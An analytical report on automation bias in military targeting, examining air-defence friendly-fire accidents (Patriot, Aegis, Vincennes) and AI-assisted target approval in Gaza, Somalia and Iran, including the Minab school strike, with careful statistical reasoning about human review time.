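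Confidence scores and explanations are easy to add to a screen but may not help people catch errors. In the aeroplane experiment, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a reassurance that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. With real software, that response would be sensible only if the description were true.

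More detailed explanations made the Israeli participants as willing to rely on software as on people, and according to the study's abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs which prompt people to verify the output independently work best. On that evidence, a button that opens the original video would be more useful than a paragraph on why the software chose the target. Good design is still necessary when users are well trained, because CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

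Research is mixed on whether slowing the work down reduces reliance on automation, although people under pressure have less attention to spare for checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that some experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aeroplanes, so either could be the cause. Some of the Australian trainees found the 20-second clips slow, and the researchers think having ample time may have made them rely less on the labels.

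Extra time is most likely to help if reviewers have relevant evidence to examine. Holbrook's participants could study the final photograph for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed was gone. A reviewer with the original video can use an extra minute to look for evidence that the software is wrong.

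## Investigations of air defence accidents

Since the 1980s, air defence crews have worked with weapons that can find, classify and engage targets by themselves. Some of their mistakes killed civilians or people on their own side, and official investigators reconstructed the events from recorded data and interviews. Their reports describe crews who, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, believed someone was about to kill them.

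### The Tornado and the silent transponder

The US Army's Patriot missile system can engage targets in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began studying the system in the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a coded radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply, but received no reply.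 The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

The software had applied its rules correctly, as a descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

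The IFF check added little, because the software already used the lack of a reply as one of the features for classifying the track. The lack of a reply was also weak evidence of an enemy, although a reply would have been good evidence of a friend. The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't show, and because the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

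Better evidence was available outside the battery, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. The crew followed their rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to spot false alarms.

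The Ministry of Defence doesn't name the engagement mode, but it says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. CSET writes that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track, which is consistent with the Tornado case. If the Tornado was shot down in that mode, the launch required approval from a person, who had a minute to decide and almost no independent evidence.

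### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before the system fired. Hawley explains that they told units to put their launchers on standby, so a Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under its command were in automatic mode, and as soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired a missile. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

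The director's order committed the weapon, so it was in effect the firing decision, but the director either didn't know that or had forgotten it under pressure. The standby rule was meant to add human control, but it did so only if the person lifting it remembered what would happen as a result.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight and believes the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

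The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would have prevented another accident like the first two, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

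### Trust, training and rare enemies

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

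The same task force found three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and only nine enemy missiles arrived.

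When sorties far outnumber engagements, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the engagements. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, so two of the 11, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the 18 percent figure, and could not have learned it from drills in which every apparent threat was real.

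Hawley blames the Army's training and its attitude to the Patriot more than the individual crews. After the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became complacent. It reduced crews' experience and training, and the training that remained relied on what an Army board called "rote drills". Long, quiet watches made the problem worse. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school told Army researchers the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

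Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. But a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, and the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley differ more on the remedy. The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise an automated system, because they are poor at staying alert for rare events and slow to regain situational awareness when one occurs. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and that he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

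The Army responded by adding oversight of engagement decisions, including similar incidents in its training and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four cases including the 2003 shootdowns, traces military accidents further back than training, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It describes another Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Operators could not have corrected this by being more sceptical of the display. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer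 long enough without a restart for it to matter.

### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data tapes from Aegis to compare what the system recorded with what the crew believed.

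| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What the system recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | New track with an IFF code of the type civilian aircraft use | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same code | A military code, so an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Inbound F-14, though one officer suggested an airliner |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Altitude correct at first, then "descending" |
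| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, still climbing | Descending towards the ship; missiles launched |

The F-14 label probably came from a misused instrument. An operator had pointed a separate IFF display at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The area the display interrogated did not move with the airliner, and the operator left it there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator attributed the reply to the airliner.

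The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The petty officer who made most of them had a screen showing a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out distances, which were falling, and others might have mistaken them for altitudes. Several operators later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

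The captain learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. During that time the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and hard turns were throwing equipment around the control room. The captain relied on an air-warfare adviser, who relied on the petty officer. The adviser did not check the altitude, though the console in front of him could show it. The large displays that senior officers shared could not show altitude.

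CSET overstates what Aegis did when it writes that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian. In the Department of Defense's report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, states that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and code, but military aircraft can also transmit that kind of code.

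Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings.

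The captain of USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat. His reasons included its path relative to his ship, the absence of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he may have made the right decision without knowing that it was an airliner. His decision was also easier, because the aircraft wasn't flying towards him.

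Fogarty's team cleared the crew of negligence, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. Those conclusions deserve less weight than the recorded data, because the investigators worked for the command that ran the operation and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder.

### Similar automation, different rules

CSET compares Patriot and Aegis to show how an organisation can shape automation bias. The two systems offer nearly the same choices. Operators can identify tracks by hand or let software do it, and they can approve each shot or watch while the system fires within set limits.

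The Army's official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might not be working properly.

CSET describes this difference but doesn't fully explain it. The difference arose partly because the services expected to face different threats. Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and hesitation could lead to the loss of a city. The Army kept the mode for the Patriot, which would operate in crowded airspace. When the Patriot first went into service, Army guidance was not to use that mode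 in combat, but the Army changed its position because of the 1991 war. Warships also have to protect themselves from aircraft and missiles, often near busy civilian routes, but a cruiser's control room has more people to share the work.

Despite the Navy's scepticism, the same 1991 manual required sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come. The crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in much the same way. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

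It is also not clear that the Vincennes crew were biased against automation, as CSET suggests they were. They accepted the military code from the IFF display without much question. The adviser who ignored the altitude on his console said he trusted the people reporting to him, not that he distrusted the computer. The crew chose the source that agreed with their existing expectation that the aircraft was an F-14.

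### Friendly fire since 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's 152-page investigation found the accident entirely avoidable.

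The equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. That night, the data link that shares aircraft positions was down for about three hours, and IFF had a history of faults that the strike group had largely left unresolved. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The Gettysburg's crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the two jets "unknown" and mistook at least one for an anti-ship missile.

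The captain had lost track of the situation and, according to the investigation, his team couldn't help him catch up. The U.S. Navy summary cites too little joint training with the rest of the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people who speak up firmly when something looks wrong) on the cruiser. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the strike group's watch officer took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire.

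The crew wrongly trusted the equipment that should have supplied a friendly signal. It was unreliable, but they took the absence of a signal as evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. The public version of the report redacts many conclusions, and the published findings don't establish how much Aegis itself contributed to the misidentification.

Investigators have established much less about two cases in 2026. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. US Central Command declined to comment on this during the investigation. On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went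 down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and that a full investigation is under way. Neither case yet provides evidence about automation.

Early accounts can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statements about Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

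### Correct refusals and prevented deaths

Accident reports can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how often crews prevent one. Suppose two crews each shoot down two friendly aircraft after false alarms, but one had refused three other false alarms and the other had refused 300. The first crew caught 60 percent of the errors and the second over 99 percent, yet the investigations of their accidents could be almost identical. Studies that compare accidents have this problem too. *Meaning-less Human Control*, for example, examines Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns alongside the airliners destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

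Correct decisions not to fire rarely appear in the public record. The decision on USS Sides is an exception, known only because another ship fired. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but gives no count. According to Air Force Times, Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg accident. That figure gives some idea of the crews' workload, but not of how many friendly aircraft they had almost shot at.

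The benefits of automation are also uncertain. The Patriots stopped nine missiles in 2003, but nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed, or how many of them a crew in semi-automatic mode would have stopped. Hawley himself thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. In such an attack, operators who trust the system too little could let missiles through.

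People also make serious targeting mistakes without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Everyone agreed, and no software had recommended anything. Ramos gave the order to fire, and the platoon wounded two fellow Rangers.

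Ramos thinks that AI which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat. This is one officer's recollection, and such a system could have helped only if the contradictions were in the data, as they were on the Vincennes. Crowe recommended that the ship's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have shown the captain that the data conflicted with the petty officer's reports. It is less certain that he would have acted on it. When an officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, and fired about three minutes later.

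## Target approval in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The Patriot and Aegis crews had a few minutes at most to decide, because they believed something was about to hit them. In a bombing campaign, the attacker usually chooses when to strike, so officers could in principle spend hours on each target. Israeli officers in Gaza and American officers in Somalia and Iran have approved strikes with the help of decision-support software. Public evidence about how carefully they did so consists mostly of leaks, casualty counts and totals of targets struck.

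### From sensor data to a strike order

The Maven Smart System begins by collecting more data than any staff could review. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. Such sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

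Computer-vision models search the images first and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst can check. The system places the detection on a map with other reports and the positions of friendly forces. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can also suggest a direction of attack and a munition. The user picks an option, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

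Buildings and bases can also come from a database that analysts have filled over many years. Software can sort and rank the entries without checking them against a recent image. Since late 2024, Anthropic's language model Claude has helped sort them. Klare writes that commanders could ask for lists of radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance, and that the system could process damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

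An anonymous American official told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* CSIS cites, that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, work that once took 50 hours would take one hour. The figures don't separate time saved on gathering data from time saved on checking it.

CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because people still validate the labels, but CSIS gives no figure for how often they reject one. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a chain of algorithms that pass their flaws on to one another. If a vision model labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the next algorithm ranks it as a target on that basis, and another selects a weapon suited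 to a troop carrier. The officer at the end of the chain sees a label, ranking and weapon that are consistent with one another because all three rest on the same mistake.

### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000. The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. The army then let units use the list to nominate junior fighters. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

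That check catches few errors. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and five of those 100 belong to women, refusing the five leaves 95 wrong names among 995, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. The officers said that police and civil defence workers were among those wrongly listed, because their communications resembled a fighter's, and the check would miss any who were men.

The 10 percent figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 of the 37,000 people. The rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a member of an armed group. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so none of these figures is a count of people killed by mistake.

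The number of targets doesn't explain why the reviews were so short. One officer described handling dozens of names a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty names would take 20 minutes, leaving most of a shift for longer checks unless other duties filled it. The officers also described constant pressure to produce more targets, so by their account the army itself had largely created the shortage of time.

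The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Officers could have ignored that rule, and the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how many did. Logs of when each officer opened and approved each file would help settle the dispute, but none are public.

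Later reporting made it harder to say how many deaths the software caused. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Some civilians therefore died because the army had accepted their deaths in advance, and identifying targets more accurately would not have saved them. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Those fighters were about 17 percent of the total, but the database left out fighters Israel had not identified, and the total covers attacks of every kind.

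The Israeli army maintains that its systems make strikes more precise. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that they have sped up both the war and civilian deaths, though they are not the only cause. It quotes Abraham's view that AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing with the legitimacy of a campaign based on data and specific targets. Both claims could be true, because a weapon can land exactly where an officer aimed it even when the file is wrong about who is there, or when the officer knowingly accepts that a family will die too.

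The officers' account also seems to conflict with the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli military personnel were reluctant to rely on software. But volunteers in an experiment don't have a commander asking for more targets, and their superiors haven't already approved the software. An officer who privately distrusts a list may still approve names from it if refusing is unwelcome.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

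In Somalia, researchers can compare strikes before and after AI arrived. According to Manson's reporting, American forces introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses that date as the dividing line. The study, a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, appeared on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives its main figures.

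| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

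The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this change is too small to be sure of. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes, from 64 to 153, is much too large to attribute to chance, but it could be expected from either looser rules or software meant to find more targets faster.

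In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more widely. Some of these changes came before December 2017, so the "before" period includes strikes under the new rules. Comparing strikes with and without AI under the same rules would be far more informative.

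The counts also vary by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, including only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. US forces have confirmed five. The military has been slow to acknowledge deaths in the past. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, both from a single attack in 2018. But New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars probably attributed too many strikes to the United States in 2024, when other countries' aircraft were also active in Somalia. That criticism concerns a later period than Shabibi's comparison.

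Early versions of Maven may well have performed poorly. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Somalia was familiar terrain, since the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That fairly answers claims that it did, but the same data can't establish that AI made strikes more dangerous.

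The software's contribution is clearer in a strike in Syria during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the people inside as three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

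A person made the firing decision at the nearby village of Barisha, but would have had no decision to make if the software had not found the vehicle. The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the people in it as a threat. Finding more vehicles helps a commander whose troops are in danger, but someone has to work out who is inside each one.

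Researchers often can't establish which strikes involved AI. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about an American strike that killed a student in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson said the US had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. A senior official had said at the time that the February strikes used AI targeting. If the spokesperson was right, the military can't compare its error rates with and without the software.

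### More than 13,000 targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. Klare reports that, by the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial targets. Hudson writes in a commentary that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

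Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools helped staff sift through data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He maintains that a human always makes the final decision. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* likewise reports a claim that humans had approved the strike. This may be true, but it doesn't establish how long they looked or what they looked at.

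The number of people who reviewed the targets is not public. If there were 20, the size of the corps' targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, and each worked one 12-hour shift on the first day, they would have had 14,400 minutes of combined review time, or an average of 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two people had to agree on every target, each would have had an average of 7.2 minutes per target.

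| Targets in a day | People who must agree | Share of the shift spent reviewing | Minutes each person has per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 percent | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 percent | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 70 percent | 5.0 |
| 342, the average over 38 days | 2 | 100 percent | 21 |

Refusals would reduce these times, because reviewers also have to read the files they reject. If they refused one nomination in five, they would need to read 1,250 files to approve 1,000, and a pair of reviewers would have 5.8 minutes for each. The command would need 167 reviewers on that day to give every target an hour from each of two people.

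Seven minutes may be enough to look at a recent image of an isolated radar station, but is probably too short to work out who uses an office block. It is still far longer than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. One officer working alone for 12 hours could have spent 43 seconds on each of the 1,000 targets.

The military had prepared many of the targets before the war, but all these figures assume that the review took place on the day of the strikes. Bases and factories can stay in a target database for years, and Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If the same 20 people had started nine days earlier, they could have spent more than two hours on each target. A commander who approved 1,000 files in a day might have been relying on careful earlier review, so the pace alone does not prove that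 control was nominal.

There is some evidence of haste, though. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The order for a large assault came in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Maven reduced the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Targets found during the war could not have had a long review beforehand either.

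Files prepared early also go out of date. If one site in 200 changes its use each year, about 34 of 1,000 sites will have changed after seven years. Even a perfect review at the start could not have caught these changes, so somebody has to check the sites again shortly before the strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children, and the total was probably between 150 and 182. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts the total at 168 or more, including more than 100 children under 12. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile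 strike that killed 165* gives 165, and Erfan's summary gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the building from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website, but American databases still listed the place as a military site.

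The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, writes that at least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but with a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Central Command later used the outdated data to produce the coordinates for the strike.

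Cohen's sources describe a failure much closer to the firing decision. They told CNN that military databases contained warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, which two sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

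If these accounts are right, the approval at Minab failed even though people still made the decision and commanders had both the authority and a reason to refuse. A lack of time per file does not fully explain the failure either. Comparing the entry with a recent image or searching for the school's name might have taken a few minutes, and the pair of reviewers in the earlier example would have had seven. It would have been more useful to require someone to make that comparison before the command could approve a site with an old file.

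Accounts of the software's role have changed over time. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as "human error in wartime". Futurism notes, however, that investigators were still examining whether AI models or other data programs had contributed. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said humans were to blame.

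No published evidence establishes that software chose the school. The wrong label was years old, and Maven could have passed it on without creating it. Klare's article gives a different impression because it says the school was on an "AI-generated target list" shortly before quoting the officials who blamed human error.

Bloomberg's September account, as Erfan relays it, gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike is stronger than this finding, which names several causes.

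Relying on Maven in that way would be an error of omission, in which people fail to look for a problem because the software hasn't warned them of one. The laboratory experiments on false labels didn't test for this. Such reliance could also fit with Cohen's account, since a commander might dismiss a general warning about old files, believing that Maven would catch any that mattered. But the two accounts could describe different people, and only the full report could show who knew what.

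Palantir, which builds Maven's main software, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could help if the function uses sources outside the target database, such as new satellite images or public maps. If it uses only the same outdated file, it may find no inconsistencies. The function could also lead more people to assume that the software has already checked the target.

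Lawfare argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. On the evidence so far, that is the most convincing explanation of the strike. The software still matters, because when it speeds up a process that relies on a bad database, officers can act on more of the bad entries before anyone corrects them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, a duty that applies however a target reached the list.

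The investigation has been slow to produce anything public. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, normally done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, had not begun by early July. Some of Cohen's sources called its absence unprecedented for such a notable strike, while a US official said that a separate investigation by an officer outside Central Command had replaced it.

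That officer submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. The same official said the delay reflected failures that went back years and needed more examination. Associated Press (2026) noted in July that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. According to Bloomberg's sources, the report had been nearly complete for months by September, but a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. No published version was known by early December.

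### Records that would separate careful review from a formality

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she doubted whether people supervising several systems would have the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. For the campaign in Iran, a few kinds of record could show whether supervisors had these.

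The time spent on each file is the easiest measure to interpret, provided that it includes work done before the war. An average isn't enough, because 14.4 minutes per target in the earlier example could mean that reviewers spent an hour on each of 240 targets and no time on the other 760. Records of individual files would show whether this happened, and whether reviewers spent longer on buildings in towns than on radar sites in the desert.

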